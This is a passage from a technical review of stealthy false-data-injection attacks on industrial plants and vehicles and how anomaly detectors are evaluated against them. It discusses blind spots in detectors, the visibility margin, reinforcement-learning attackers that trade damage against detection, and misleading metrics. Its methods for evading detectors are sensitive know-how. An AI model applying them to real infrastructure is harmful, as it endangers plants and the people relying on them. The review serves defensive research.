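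This reaction may be the harder obstacle. Zizzo and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the attacker could not send separate data to the PLC and the detector, so the same false readings had to carry out the physical attack and fool an autoencoder. Even with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states, that attacker found no effective alteration. The success rates in this section therefore apply mainly to an attacker who can falsify the detector's data separately, and they probably overstate the threat from someone who has only tampered with a sensor. Testing the second kind of attacker properly requires a simulated or real plant that responds to the false readings.

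An attacker working from a recorded file can also use readings that would not yet exist in a live attack. CorrShift tests a whole block of rows before choosing its shift, so on SWaT it would need the next minute's readings in advance. Erba and colleagues instead calculated each alteration from the data available at that moment. Their black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds per row on WADI, which records one row a second. Their white-box attack averaged 0.60 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.41, so many of its alterations would probably have come too late.

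They also tried both attacks on the physical WADI testbed while it was running. The team manipulated actuators in five ways, and the detector caught four of the manipulations without concealment and none with either kind of concealment. The team simulated the change to the sensor values, so this test also left out the controller's reaction. Five runs without an alarm are compatible with a true alarm rate of up to 45%.

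Reusing the same recordings limits how much new studies can add. Four of the five studies discussed here used SWaT, whose 36 attacks all came from one team and one small plant. Testing more detectors on these attacks shows more about the detectors but doesn't add any independent attacks.

Researchers could measure the harm instead of assuming it, without running a new experiment. The unaltered file contains the true water levels and flows, unless the original attack falsified those readings too. For each attack that aimed to overflow a tank, they could check whether and when the level reached the rim, which would give the time to harm needed for J(R). These results would hold for any plant whose controller doesn't receive the false data.

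## Recorded plant data: causing a wrong decision without an alarm

An attacker who can change data but not the process itself can still do harm by misleading a model whose predictions people act on, such as a fault classifier that technicians use to decide when to repair a pump. The attacker's goal is then to cause a wrong decision without raising an alarm. Recorded data are better suited to studying this goal than to studying concealment, because researchers can rerun both the classifier and the detector on each altered record to check whether the attack succeeded instead of assuming it did.

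Early work measured wrong predictions but not alarms. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (2019) altered simulated engine data and measured the effect on three neural networks that predict how long an engine will last. The paper treats the attacks as stealthy because the changes are small enough to pass a sensor's basic fault check. Chebolu and colleagues (preprint, October 2026) report wrong predictions, alarms and the joint rate J on the same cases.

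### The hydraulic rig

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition monitoring of hydraulic systems* (2018) supplies the data, which Helwig, Pignanelli and Schütze recorded on a test rig. One circuit does the work, another cools and filters the oil, and a tank connects them. The rig repeats a 60-second load cycle, and the file holds 2,205 cycles, or about 37 hours of operation. Its 17 channels cover six pressures, four temperatures, two flows, motor power, vibration and three calculated measures of efficiency and cooling. The experimenters varied the condition of four parts, which gives four prediction tasks:

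| Part | Grades | Best condition | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler | 3 | Full efficiency | Close to total failure |
| Valve | 4 | Optimal switching | Close to total failure |
| Pump | 3 | No leakage | Severe leakage |
| Accumulator (stores oil under pressure) | 4 | 130 bar | 90 bar, close to total failure |

Chebolu and colleagues trained models to predict these conditions and a separate detector to check whether the channels are consistent with each other. They repeated the experiment on five splits of the data. They set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, which at one decision a minute means 72 false alarms a day. One detector reached 3.18%, or about 46 a day. Few control rooms would accept either number. A plant would probably raise the threshold, and more attacks would then go undetected.

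The simulated attacker can multiply a channel's whole recording of a cycle by a constant (a gain) or add a constant to it (a bias). If a pressure averages 100 bar with a standard deviation of 10 bar, a 2% gain changes these to 102 and 10.2 bar, while a bias of 2 bar raises the average to 102 bar and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The models use such summaries of each cycle, and Chebolu and colleagues recalculate them from the altered recording, which prevents impossible combinations such as an average above the maximum. The simulation excludes changes that vary within a cycle, which a real attacker might be able to make.

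A verified failure is a cycle that the prediction model got right and the detector did not flag before the attack, but for which the altered readings produce a falsely healthy prediction and no alarm. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a study of image detectors, also calculates its joint rate only among inputs that the classifier originally got right. This definition counts a valve with a small lag that is predicted to be perfect the same as a failing cooler that is predicted to be fully efficient. A maintenance manager would be unlikely to consider these errors equally serious, so the joint rate measures how often the attack misleads the model but not the severity of the resulting errors.

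### Four attacks on the same cases

Of the four attacks, random changes use neither the prediction model nor the detector. The task-gradient attack follows the prediction model's gradient without accounting for the detector, and generic stealth keeps the detector's response small without accounting for the prediction. The task-conditioned attack uses both models to search for the change that disturbs the detector least for a given shift in the prediction.

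| Attack | Median alarm rate | Highest possible median J |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| Task gradient | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| Generic stealth | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Task-conditioned | 49.2% | 50.8% |

The last column follows from the alarm rate, because J can't exceed the share of attempts that raise no alarm. The task-gradient attack causes the most wrong predictions, but its alarm rate never fell below 94.8%, so its J can't be above 5.2%. It triggers the alarm about as often as random changes do.

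The task-conditioned attack caused more than twice as many falsely reassuring predictions as the generic stealth attack, and it had the higher joint rate on four of the five splits. Many of the generic attack's attempts raised no alarm but also failed to cause a wrong prediction. A study that reported only alarms would have ranked generic stealth as the most dangerous of the four attacks, which puts these two in the wrong order on most splits. The task-gradient attack would have ranked first if the study had reported only wrong predictions.

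The advantage over generic stealth is less certain than the difference from the task-gradient attack. Even if the two stealthy attacks were equally good, the task-conditioned attack would win at least four of five independent splits 19% of the time, and these splits are not independent because they reuse the same 2,205 cycles. The advantage also appeared mainly at small perturbation budgets, probably because the attack relies on how both models respond to tiny changes, and those responses may be different when the change is large.

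If alarms were unrelated to errors, the task-conditioned attack should also have won more clearly. It caused over twice as many errors as generic stealth and left 50.8% of attempts without an alarm, compared with 63.5% for generic stealth, so its joint rate should have been at least 1.6 times as high. Instead it lost a split, which suggests that changes that mislead the model are also more likely to trigger the detector, though medians can hide large differences between splits.

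### The visibility margin

To find weak spots without trying every attack, Chebolu and colleagues calculate the least evidence an attacker must give the detector per unit of harm. They call this the task-conditioned visibility margin.

Let $b$ be the attacker's changes to the gains and biases of a chosen group of channels. If the changes are small, the prediction model's output shifts by about $u^{\top}b$, where $u$ is its gradient. The detector's residual shifts by about $Jb$, where the matrix $J$ (not the joint rate) describes how the residual responds to each change. With $\Omega$ as the covariance of the normal noise in the residual, the margin is

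$$\Gamma = \min_{u^{\top}b\,=\,1}\;\sqrt{(Jb)^{\top}\,\Omega^{-1}\,(Jb)}.$$

The square root measures the residual's shift in units of its normal noise. A margin of 2 means that any attack that moves the prediction by one unit moves the residual by at least two standard deviations. A margin of zero means that some change moves the prediction without moving the residual, at least to first order.

Nobody has to search for the minimum. Write $A = J^{\top}\Omega^{-1}J$, and suppose that every change that affects the prediction also affects the residual. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

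$$1 = u^{\top}b \;\le\; \sqrt{u^{\top}A^{\dagger}u}\;\sqrt{b^{\top}Ab}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{u^{\top}A^{\dagger}u}},$$

where $A^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, which equals the ordinary inverse if $A$ has one. One attack reaches this minimum exactly. If some change affects the prediction but not the residual, $\Gamma$ is zero.

In the power-grid example with two meters, the margin depends on which meters the attacker controls. The prediction is the average of the two readings, and the detector checks their difference, with noise of one unit. An attacker who controls one meter has to add 2 to its reading to raise the average by 1. This also changes the difference by 2, so the margin is 2. An attacker who controls both meters can add 1 to each, which leaves the difference unchanged, so the margin is zero. This second case is false data injection. Chebolu and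 colleagues prove a version for nonlinear models. They show that, under a technical condition on $J$, a blind direction is the start of a path along which the detector's output stays exactly constant while the prediction changes, at least at first.

The margin also depends on the task. Suppose a detector's residual responds with strength 1 to one change and with strength $\varepsilon$ to another. A model that uses only the first change has a margin of 1, and one that uses only the second has a margin of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the alarm sounds at three noise units, an attacker could move the first model's output by 3 units and the second's by 300, ignoring random noise. The detector and its false-positive rate are the same in both cases, so no single score for the detector could describe both. Like the output-to-output gain, the margin compares harm and evidence for the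 same attack, but for one set of readings instead of a whole attack over time.

The difference between a small margin and a zero margin matters more the longer an attack continues. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the attacker needs to move the prediction by 2 units. Each cycle then provides 0.2 standard deviations of evidence, too little for a test on that cycle alone to detect the attack reliably. But if the attacker repeats the change every minute and the noise is independent between cycles, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of cycles. It reaches about 1.5 standard deviations after an hour and 7.6 after a day, so a stateful test would almost certainly detect the attack. If the margin is exactly zero and the detector is linear, no evidence accumulates, however long the attack continues.

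An operator could respond to a zero margin by adding a sensor. Chebolu and colleagues prove that an extra independent check can never lower the margin, and suggest using the margin to decide where to put one. In the case of two meters on the same pipe, adding a third that the attacker cannot control would raise the margin above zero.

### Why tests with random changes miss blind spots

One detector on the hydraulic data flagged 82.8% of random changes to single channels. For the same detector, Chebolu and colleagues paired groups of one to four channels with prediction tasks and found a margin of zero in 64.7% of the pairs. A margin of zero means that at least one harmful direction is invisible to first order, which can be true even when the detector flags most random changes.

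A random change almost never points in exactly that direction. In the two-meter example, suppose the alarm sounds when the readings differ by more than 1. A change of length 10 in a random direction, applied to the pair of readings, then sets it off about 95% of the time. An attacker who changes both readings by the same amount is never caught. Testing one channel at a time would make this detector look even better, because every large change to a single meter raises the alarm.

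The 64.7% isn't a failure rate, because a zero margin shows only that the prediction can start to move without an alarm. The model's answer changes only if the output moves far enough to cross into another grade. Before that happens, the attacker may run out of budget, or the detector may begin to respond as the change grows. Chebolu and colleagues therefore test each suspected weakness with an attack of realistic size, using the exact effect of gains and biases on the summaries. They count a failure only if that attack changes the model's answer without raising an alarm.

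The figure also depends on the assumption that an attacker can control each channel separately. The repository labels two of the 17 channels, cooling efficiency and cooling power, as virtual. If the plant calculates them from other sensors, a false temperature would change them too, unless the attacker also tampers with the calculation. Some of the combinations might therefore be harder to exploit in a working plant than the margin implies.

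### Choosing which channels to check

Seventeen channels can form 3,213 groups of one to four channels. Four prediction tasks bring the total to 12,852 combinations, and testing each with a full attack could take a long time. Calculating a margin takes about 85 microseconds, so an engineer could rank all the combinations for one cycle in about a second.

To test the ranking, Chebolu and colleagues gave each method ten checks on held-out groups of channels. Checking in order of margin found a median of four verified failures, compared with two for a ranking based on alarms and none for random order. This is a useful improvement for an operator with time for only ten checks. The result held for three ways of estimating the noise in the residual, so it doesn't depend on getting that estimate exactly right.

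But a simpler ranking that ignores the detector and uses only the size of the task gradient did about as well. The task gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to the channels. The high share of zero margins may explain this result. If the detector is blind to most combinations, the margin can't separate them, and the best remaining guide is how far the attacker can move the prediction. The margin might have a clearer advantage on a detector with fewer blind spots.

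This near tie is consistent with the poor stealth of the task-gradient attack, which follows the gradient without trying to avoid an alarm. The engineer can instead use the gradient to find which channels matter most to the prediction, then look for a way to alter them without raising an alarm.

Four failures in ten checks also don't mean that 40% of attacks on the rig would succeed unnoticed. Those ten were the ones that looked weakest in the ranking, and each check tests only whether a failure exists, not how often an attacker would find it.

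### Other detectors and less informed attackers

The margin can be calculated for any detector whose response to small changes is known, including neural networks. Chebolu and colleagues applied it to GDN, which learns which sensors are related and represents them as a graph, and TranAD, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The margin helped rank the vulnerable configurations for both. They also tried it on a model that predicts crop yields in India from five data sources. It identified six groups of sources with blind spots, and the same six appeared when they varied the numerical settings. This suggests that the method isn't specific to hydraulics, although crop data have little in common with data from a control loop.

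The calculation needs the gradients of both the prediction model and the detector, which an outside attacker wouldn't normally have. They could train substitutes on stolen data, but the real detector may notice changes that the substitute misses. Retraining alone exposed many of the attacks that Zizzo and colleagues had hidden, but some blind spots should remain. If no other channel can confirm two meters' readings, any detector that uses the same channels will have difficulty noticing when both are wrong by the same amount.

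An operator who tests only attacks that ignore the detector may badly underestimate an informed attacker. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) studied the opposite error, in which false readings make a healthy engine look close to failure. On simulated turbofan data, a detector that measures how far the readings lie from their normal distribution reduced the success of a fixed attack to zero, with false alarms on 1.9% of clean records. When the attacker knew the threshold and adapted to it, the attack caused the wrong decision without an alarm on 50.4% of the healthy records tested. A monitor that used a physical rule (an engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle) limited the success of a single adapted change to 4.6%. But an idealised attacker who shifted the readings gradually still succeeded on 63.8%, for much the same reason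 that a slow drift defeats CUSUM.

### From a wrong prediction to damage

Chebolu and colleagues limit their claims about what the margin can predict. Across all operating states and attacks on the rig, the rank correlation between margin and harm was −0.075. If a larger margin reliably meant less harm, it would be close to −1. An engineer can therefore use margins to decide what to check first within one audit, but a margin of 0.5 in one operating state is not necessarily safer than 0.3 in another. The formula describes very small changes, so it may not hold for an attack large enough to flip a prediction.

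The joint rates come from one laboratory rig. Blakely's comparison of a simulated chemical process with a real sodium facility suggests which parts of the result might carry over to other plants. Detector rankings were positively correlated between the two, but alarm rates differed. By analogy, the order of the four attacks seems more likely to hold elsewhere than the task-conditioned attack's 49.2% alarm rate.

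The largest gap is between a wrong prediction and physical damage. ud din and Ahmed counted an attack on a car as successful only if the car crossed a physical limit. On the hydraulic rig, the prediction changes nothing by itself. A wrong prediction can make a failing cooler look healthy, so that a technician postpones the repair and the oil later overheats. If the technician inspects the cooler anyway, the attack does no harm.

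To postpone a repair, the attacker would probably have to mislead the model for many cycles, but J counts each altered cycle separately. A detector with a false-positive rate of 3.18% would flag about 320 of the 10,080 cycles in a week without an attack, and about 504 if an attack raised the rate to only 5%. No single alarm would look unusual, but an operator who compared weekly totals could notice the increase long before the cooler failed. The joint rate for one cycle could therefore overstate the threat to slow decisions such as maintenance, unless the attacker has found a direction that the detector doesn't respond to at all.

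## Simulated plants and hardware-in-the-loop tests

Stored data can't show how the plant would react to an attack. In a closed loop, a controller acts on the false data and the process responds, so researchers can measure the harm and the alarms in the same run.

This can change the result even for a simple attack on the tank. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.1 m from every level reading. On recorded data, the reported level would peak at 0.7 m and the valve would appear to close too early in every cycle, which a detector could easily catch. In a closed loop, the PLC responds to the false readings by filling until the reported level is 0.8 m. The true level then peaks at 0.9 m, while the reported level looks normal. Only the first false reading, which drops suddenly by 0.1 m, would trigger the stateless test.

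The simplest closed-loop test runs everything in software. A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real controller or network to a computer that calculates how the process would respond and returns the sensor signals in real time. The test includes real message timing, rounding and delays without risking damage to a plant. But the process is still simulated, so the measured harm is only as accurate as the simulation.

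### Spear and the detectors tested against it

In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built an automated attacker called Spear and a detector that learns from its attacks. They tested both on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and on a real robotic arm that stacks six plastic blocks into a pyramid. Spear prioritises attacks that push the system far from normal operation and differ from those it has already tried. Its score for a candidate attack has no term for alarms.

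On the chemical plant, 205 of the 223 attacks in the training set (91.93%) succeeded. An attack counted as successful if the plant crossed a safety limit and shut itself down within seven hours of the attack. No anomaly detector was running, so this result gives the attack success rate S but not J. Operators would always notice a shutdown, so an attack here is stealthy only if it gives them no warning beforehand.

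Some of these shutdowns might have happened without the attack. Hu and colleagues added drift to the simulated sensors and excluded runs in which drift shut the plant down during the first five hours, before the attack. Drift could presumably also shut it down in the next seven hours. Runs with drift but no attack would show how much of the 91.93% is due to Spear.

The robotic arm's published success rate of 49% is a J, because Hu and colleagues count only attacks that stopped the arm from finishing its pyramid without setting off its built-in alarm. The other published rate, which is much higher, is an S, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Of 200 attacks on the arm, 98 succeeded by this definition, 69 set off the alarm and paused the arm at once, and 33 failed. If a pause also counts as harm, S is 83.5%, J is 49%, and the alarm missed 59% of the successful attacks.

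Hu and colleagues then ran four detectors on new attacks. Three are neural networks (LSTM, CNN and GRU) that predict the next readings and flag large errors. The fourth is a classifier trained on Spear's earlier attacks. The last column below follows from the published counts, with 113 attempts on the plant and 100 on the arm:

| System and detector | Successful attacks detected | Runs with a false alarm | J |
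|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, trained on Spear | 89 of 103 | 7 of 103 | 12% |
| Plant, LSTM, CNN or GRU | 103 of 103 | 36 to 38 of 103 | 0% |
| Arm, built-in alarm only | 0 of 44 | not given | 44% |
| Arm, trained on Spear | 38 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 6% |
| Arm, LSTM | 14 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 30% |
| Arm, CNN | 8 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 36% |
| Arm, GRU | 5 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 39% |

The same attacks on the plant have a J of 0% or 12%, depending on the detector, but the detectors with 0% also raise far more false alarms. If the false alarms were counted over the five hours before each attack, the LSTM, CNN and GRU detectors raise one about every 14 hours, and the detector trained on Spear raises one every three days. A fair comparison would set all four detectors to the same false-alarm rate. The two values of J for the detector trained on Spear are probably too low for a determined attacker, because the detector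 had learned from Spear's earlier attacks and Spear did not try to avoid it in the final test.

An alarm on the plant may also come too late. The fastest attack caused a shutdown after 346 samples, and the detectors need 100 consecutive suspicious windows before they raise an alarm. Hu and colleagues give the sampling interval as 0.5 seconds, but 24,000 samples in a 12-hour run works out to 1.8 seconds. At 1.8 seconds, the detectors could raise an alarm after three minutes at the earliest and the plant shut down after about ten, so the operators had at most about seven minutes to respond.

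### Attackers trained on damage and detection

Other researchers include avoiding detection in the attacker's objective. In 2022, Khazraei and colleagues trained neural networks to increase a system's estimation error while keeping the residual close to normal. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* notes that training these networks requires access to the victim's own estimator.

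Later attackers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn higher rewards. The reward formula therefore determines how much damage the attacker will give up to avoid an alarm.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Adversarial Attack and Defense in Industrial Control Systems* (2024) allows no trade-off. The attacker aims to overflow SWaT's raw-water tank by keeping its outlet pump off while four falsified sensors make the pump appear to be running. If the detector flags any reading, the reward is negative. Otherwise, it depends on the true water level $h$:

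$$\text{reward} = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{(h_{max}+h_{min})/2}{h_{max}-h}\right).$$

Under this reward function, no amount of damage makes up for triggering an alarm. If the limits are the tank's normal range of 490 to 826 mm, the reward is about 0.8 when the water is 100 mm below the maximum and 1.8 when it is 10 mm below.

The detector checks whether each sensor reading is within its normal range and applies six rules, such as a limit on how fast the level may rise when the valve is open and the pump is off. After the attacker had trained for 10,000 episodes, the detector caught every attack. It caught 50.7% after 20,000 episodes and none after 60,000. Each episode ended when the detector flagged the attack, so the attacker probably set off well over 10,000 alarms while learning. Such an attacker would therefore need a private copy of the detector to practise on.

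The final 0% detection rate also doesn't show that the tank overflowed. The true level rose by about 0.5 mm per step and the reported level by 0.1 mm, so the attack hid about 40 mm of water in 100 steps. At that rate, the true level would take about 670 steps to cross the whole normal range. The simulation kept the PLC's commands fixed, so it left out the controller's reaction. The detector used only four sensors, and the attacker controlled all of them, so an attack that satisfied every rule was always possible.

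Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, use a weighted sum instead:

$$\text{reward} = 0.55\,D + 0.45\,(1-C),$$

where $D$ is the disturbance to the process and $C$ the detectability of the attack. If both run from 0 to 1, a maximally disruptive attack that always triggers the alarm earns 0.55, and a harmless attack that never does earns 0.45. J would be zero for both. An attacker trained on this reward is therefore not necessarily the one with the highest undetected success rate.

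This attacker delays messages between a PLC and the equipment of a liquid-mixing rig, which wears out the valves and spoils the mixture. Pasikhani and colleagues trained it in simulation and then tested it on a physical rig with a Siemens PLC. They report recall for five neural-network detectors. The table shows a cautious strategy called "low and slow", with randomly delayed messages for comparison. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall:

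| Attacker | Attack data flagged (recall) | False alarms per 100 attack windows |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays | 84% to 99% | 0.3 to 19 |
| Low and slow, black-box | 69% to 70% | 68 |
| Low and slow, grey-box | 28% to 37% | 24 to 31 |
| Low and slow, white-box | at most 0.1% | under 0.1 |

In the black-box test, the detectors still flagged about 70% of the attack data, but they raised almost as many false alarms as true ones. Recall alone doesn't show how well they worked, because that also depends on how much normal data the test contained. If it contained equal amounts of normal and attack data, the detectors flagged 68% of the normal data as well, so they could hardly tell the two apart. If there was ten times as much normal data, they flagged only 7% of it and detected the attack fairly well.

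The false alarms also make the rows hard to compare. An attacker's knowledge shouldn't affect how often a detector flags normal data, yet the number of false alarms fell from 68 to less than 0.1 as that knowledge increased. The detectors, their thresholds or the test data may have differed between settings, so the fall in recall from 70% to 0.1% may not be due to the attacker's knowledge alone.

Pasikhani and colleagues also tested an aggressive strategy, "smash and grab", which pushed the process 9% away from its setpoint, compared with 3% for low and slow. For a black-box attacker, recall was about 70% for both strategies, so choosing low and slow meant two-thirds less impact for almost no gain in stealth. Low and slow improved stealth more with grey-box knowledge, where the aggressive strategy had a recall of about 60%. (One published recall of 29% doesn't match its F1 score, which implies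 59%.) With white-box knowledge, both strategies went almost undetected. These comparisons assume that each strategy's impact was similar at every level of knowledge, because there is only one impact figure per strategy.

Pasikhani and colleagues chose the weights 0.55 and 0.45 after trying five pairs. As the weight on damage rose from 0.40 to 0.70, the extra valve movements rose from 4.9% to 10.8%. The stealth score, which is one minus the average recall, stayed between 0.84 and 0.88, so over this range of weights the attacker could more than double the wear with little loss of stealth.

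With the chosen weights, the valves moved 7.9% more often. If wear depends only on the number of movements, a valve that should last ten years would fail after about nine years and three months. The attack would have to stay hidden for years to do that much harm, so a detection rate per window is little help in predicting whether the operators would eventually notice. Spoiled batches would appear much sooner, and a quality check might reveal them even if no detector flagged the attack.

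### One attack against six detectors

Researchers can also train an attacker against one kind of detector and then test which other kinds detect it. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* trains a neural network on recordings of normal driving to falsify a car's reported position in its lane. The training objective rewards a large change and penalises residuals outside the normal range. In a closed-loop simulation, the car strayed up to 2.51 m, although it had only 0.9 m of room on either side.

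When the training objective lacked both the reward for impact and the part that makes the false data resemble normal data, the deviation was only 0.16 m, less than the car's normal tracking error. With only the reward for impact, the alarm rate rose to 75.5%.

The attack was designed to avoid tests on the size of the residual, such as the residual monitor's. The same attack was then run against five intrusion detectors, each set to a 1% false-positive rate:

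| Detector | Data it uses | Attack samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Residual monitor | All three measured channels | 0.7% (0.91% in normal driving) |
| CANet | Attacked channel only | 0.1% |
| INDRA | Attacked channel only | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | Several channels | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB, trained on this attack | Several channels | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB, trained on this attack | Several channels | 27.9% |

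The attack evaded only the first two of the five intrusion detectors, although the abstract describes all five as evaded. At 1,000 samples a second, the other three each flagged an average of 227 to 279 samples a second during the attack, compared with about 10 in normal driving. A rule that warns the driver after 50 flagged samples in a second would probably detect the attack, unless false alarms also come in large bursts. A claim of stealth is therefore incomplete unless it names the detector and the rule that turns its output into a warning.

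But detection may still come too late. The three detectors probably respond to the effect of the car's movement on the other channels, so they may flag few samples until the car is off course. J(R) requires the time of the first warning, which can't be determined from the share of flagged samples.

Even the residual monitor's own data might reveal the attack. Its statistic averages 3.01 in normal driving and fell to 2.21 during the attack, possibly because the false signal has less random noise than a real sensor's. If the normal noise is Gaussian and the samples are independent, the average over one second has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the drop is about ten standard deviations. A monitor that also raised an alarm for unusually small residuals could detect this within a second. Changes in driving conditions might shift the average too, so such a monitor would need its own false-alarm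 test.

The attack was also tested in a hardware-in-the-loop setup that connected a simulated Scania truck to a physical vehicle network. The truck ran on cruise control over a hilly route with target speeds between 30 and 90 km/h. Its speed deviated from normal by up to 7.7 km/h, and the detection statistic exceeded its threshold in 0.43% of samples. This suggests that the attack can work with real message timing and rounding. But the result covers only the residual detector, and the three detectors that responded to the car might also respond to the truck. The speed deviation has no stated safety limit, so it measures impact but does not show that the attack caused a hazard.

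### How long the harm lasts

An attack's impact can be measured by how long the car stays outside its lane, as well as by its largest deviation. The attack that moved the car by 2.51 m kept it outside its lane for 3.37 seconds. The attack in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* moved it by only 1.25 m but kept it outside for 9.21 seconds. At the simulated speed of 20 km/h, the car would drive about 19 m outside its lane in the first case and 51 m in the second.

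Which attack is worse depends on what is beside the road. Only the first would make the vehicle reach a barrier two metres from the centre of the lane. If the danger is oncoming traffic in the next lane, the second attack leaves more time for a collision. In an industrial plant, a brief pressure peak might burst a pipe, while a smaller rise in temperature might do harm only if it lasts for hours.

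How long the plant stays in the unsafe state also determines whether a late alarm is useful, so researchers should publish that time along with the times to harm and to the first alarm. A simulation records all three without extra work.

The second attack was also harder to detect. None of the seven monitors used against it flagged more than 2.4% of samples, compared with up to 27.9% for the attack that moved the car farther. The two studies trained their attackers differently, so the size of the deviation may not be the only reason for the gap. But ranking the attacks by peak deviation alone would put the easier one to detect first.

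### Knowledge and feasibility

ud din and Ahmed compared their attacker, who learns from recorded traffic, with one who knows the car's exact equations, its estimator and the detector's statistics. Both did similar damage and avoided the monitors about equally well. ISO/SAE 21434 allows assessors to score the effort an attack requires, including the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge. The attack based on recordings needed 13 fewer points, which raised its feasibility rating from Low to High.

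This usefully corrects worst-case calculations that assume the attacker fully knows the system. If a less informed attacker can do almost the same damage, those calculations overstate the threat by less than one might expect. It also affects the risk rating, because two attacks with the same J can differ greatly in how many people could carry them out.

The attack may be easier to learn in simulation than on a real car, because the simulated car follows linear equations with constant coefficients and the attacker fits a linear model to its data. The attacker estimated the normal residual limit at 0.1388, close to the true value of 0.1375. A real car, with worn tyres and changing loads, would be harder to predict. Ud din and Ahmed tested the attack on a manoeuvre absent from the training data, but the equations were the same. The attack does require less knowledge, but its similar performance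 needs testing on a real vehicle.

### Simulator error

Simulators are usually most accurate near normal operation, but a successful attack moves the system away from it. The frozen position signal described earlier moved the simulated car as much as 64 m off course in 9.6 seconds, although a car at 20 km/h can travel only 53 m in that time in any direction. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, a version of the attack without the penalty for large residuals reached an impact of 7,827, compared with 2.51 for the full attack. These results show that the simulated car lacks some of a real car's physical limits.

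For the frozen signal, the error hardly affects whether the car eventually left its lane, but it matters more for the time to harm. The stealthy attack of ud din and Ahmed kept the car outside its lane for 9.21 of 9.6 seconds, so the car must have left within 0.39 seconds, while driving about 2 m. A real car would probably take longer to move 0.9 m sideways. The earlier conclusion that no driver could react to the frozen signal in time is therefore also doubtful. A real driver might have longer to respond, and J(R) would then be lower than in the simulation.

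Researchers can look for such errors by checking whether speeds, accelerations and levels stay physically possible throughout the attack. They can also repeat the attack with slightly different masses, flows or friction. If a small change turns most successes into failures, the success rate describes that simulation more than the system it represents.

### Noise that is too clean

Simulated noise can distort the alarm rate even if the physics is accurate. Both car simulations use Gaussian noise. But *Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) points out that residuals from real wheel-speed and engine-speed sensors have heavy tails, meaning large errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts.

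Suppose the tank's simulated level sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. A stateless threshold of 1.3 mm then gives a 1% nominal alarm rate. If splashing in the real tank makes 2% of the residuals about 5 mm larger, the same threshold would flag about 3% of normal readings. To return to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 5 mm, and an attacker could then shift each reading almost four times as far without raising an alarm. The simulation would therefore understate both the number of false alarms and the size of the changes an attacker could make undetected.

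Hu and colleagues' simulated chemical plant provides some evidence of this effect. They deliberately added sensor drift, and they attribute the many false alarms from the LSTM, CNN and GRU detectors to it. Without drift, those detectors might have caught every attack with few false alarms, and would then have looked much better than the detector trained on Spear.

Clean noise can also make an attack look more harmful than it would be. ud din and colleagues studied an attacker who may falsify only a certain share of readings, a perturbation budget measured in time instead of size. The attack reverses the sign of the residual when the residual is large. The residual's size stays the same, so a detector that measures only size should raise no more alarms than usual.

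An older version of this attack decides when to act by using the exact plant model and assuming Gaussian noise. With heavy-tailed noise, its attack rate missed the target by up to 8.96%. At a budget of 30%, it degraded the system by a factor of 1.37 instead of the intended 1.84. A version that sets its trigger from recorded data stayed within 1% to 2% of the budget. A test with Gaussian noise alone would have overstated the damage from the older attack.

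Ud din and colleagues describe their attack as hidden from any residual-based detector, but their own account of real noise suggests an exception. They note that physical limits, such as a fully open valve, can make large errors more common in one direction than the other. Reversing the sign would then produce errors that are rare in normal operation, and a detector that checks direction as well as size might flag them.

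## Physical testbeds and traffic from a working plant

Researchers who attack real equipment don't have to guess its noise or physical limits. Urbina and colleagues ran their attacks on SWaT, the room-size treatment plant that produced the dataset of the same name. They also used a simulated power grid and traffic recorded at a working water utility. No earlier study in their survey had combined all three.

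### Why ROC curves fail against an adaptive attacker

The first experiments targeted the stage of the plant that controls acidity. A pump starts adding hydrochloric acid when the pH sensor reads above 7.05 and stops when it reads below 6.95. Water below pH 5 would damage the plant's filter membranes, pipes and probes. The detector used a simple linear model of how the pump changes the pH, with either a stateless test or CUSUM. Each test had a threshold that gave a 1% probability of a false alarm.

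When the team falsified the pH reading so that the pump kept adding acid, both tests raised an alarm. When the team kept the pump running while its reported status was off, only CUSUM raised an alarm. CUSUM also detected several random attacks, so its detection rate was 100%.

Researchers often summarise such results in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes and the attacks stay the same. But the adaptive attacker described earlier stays just below whatever threshold is set, so every detector, good or useless, has the same flat ROC curve at a detection rate of zero. Urbina and colleagues point out that accuracy, expected cost and most other popular scores also fail because they depend on the detection rate.

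The undetected success rate J is still meaningful here. If the attacker is never detected, U is 100% and J equals S. The detector can then lower J only by making hidden attacks too weak to reach their goal.

### Damage against false alarms

Urbina and colleagues therefore replace both axes of the ROC curve. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as centimetres of water per minute. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms. Raising the detection threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets an undetected attack cause larger deviations. If one detector's curve lies below another's, that detector limits undetected attacks to smaller deviations for the same false alarm rate.

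They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-positive rate partly because attacks are rare. A detector that checks a reading every ten seconds with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises about 3,150 false alarms a year. If the plant is attacked once a year, almost every alarm is false, even though 0.1% sounds low.

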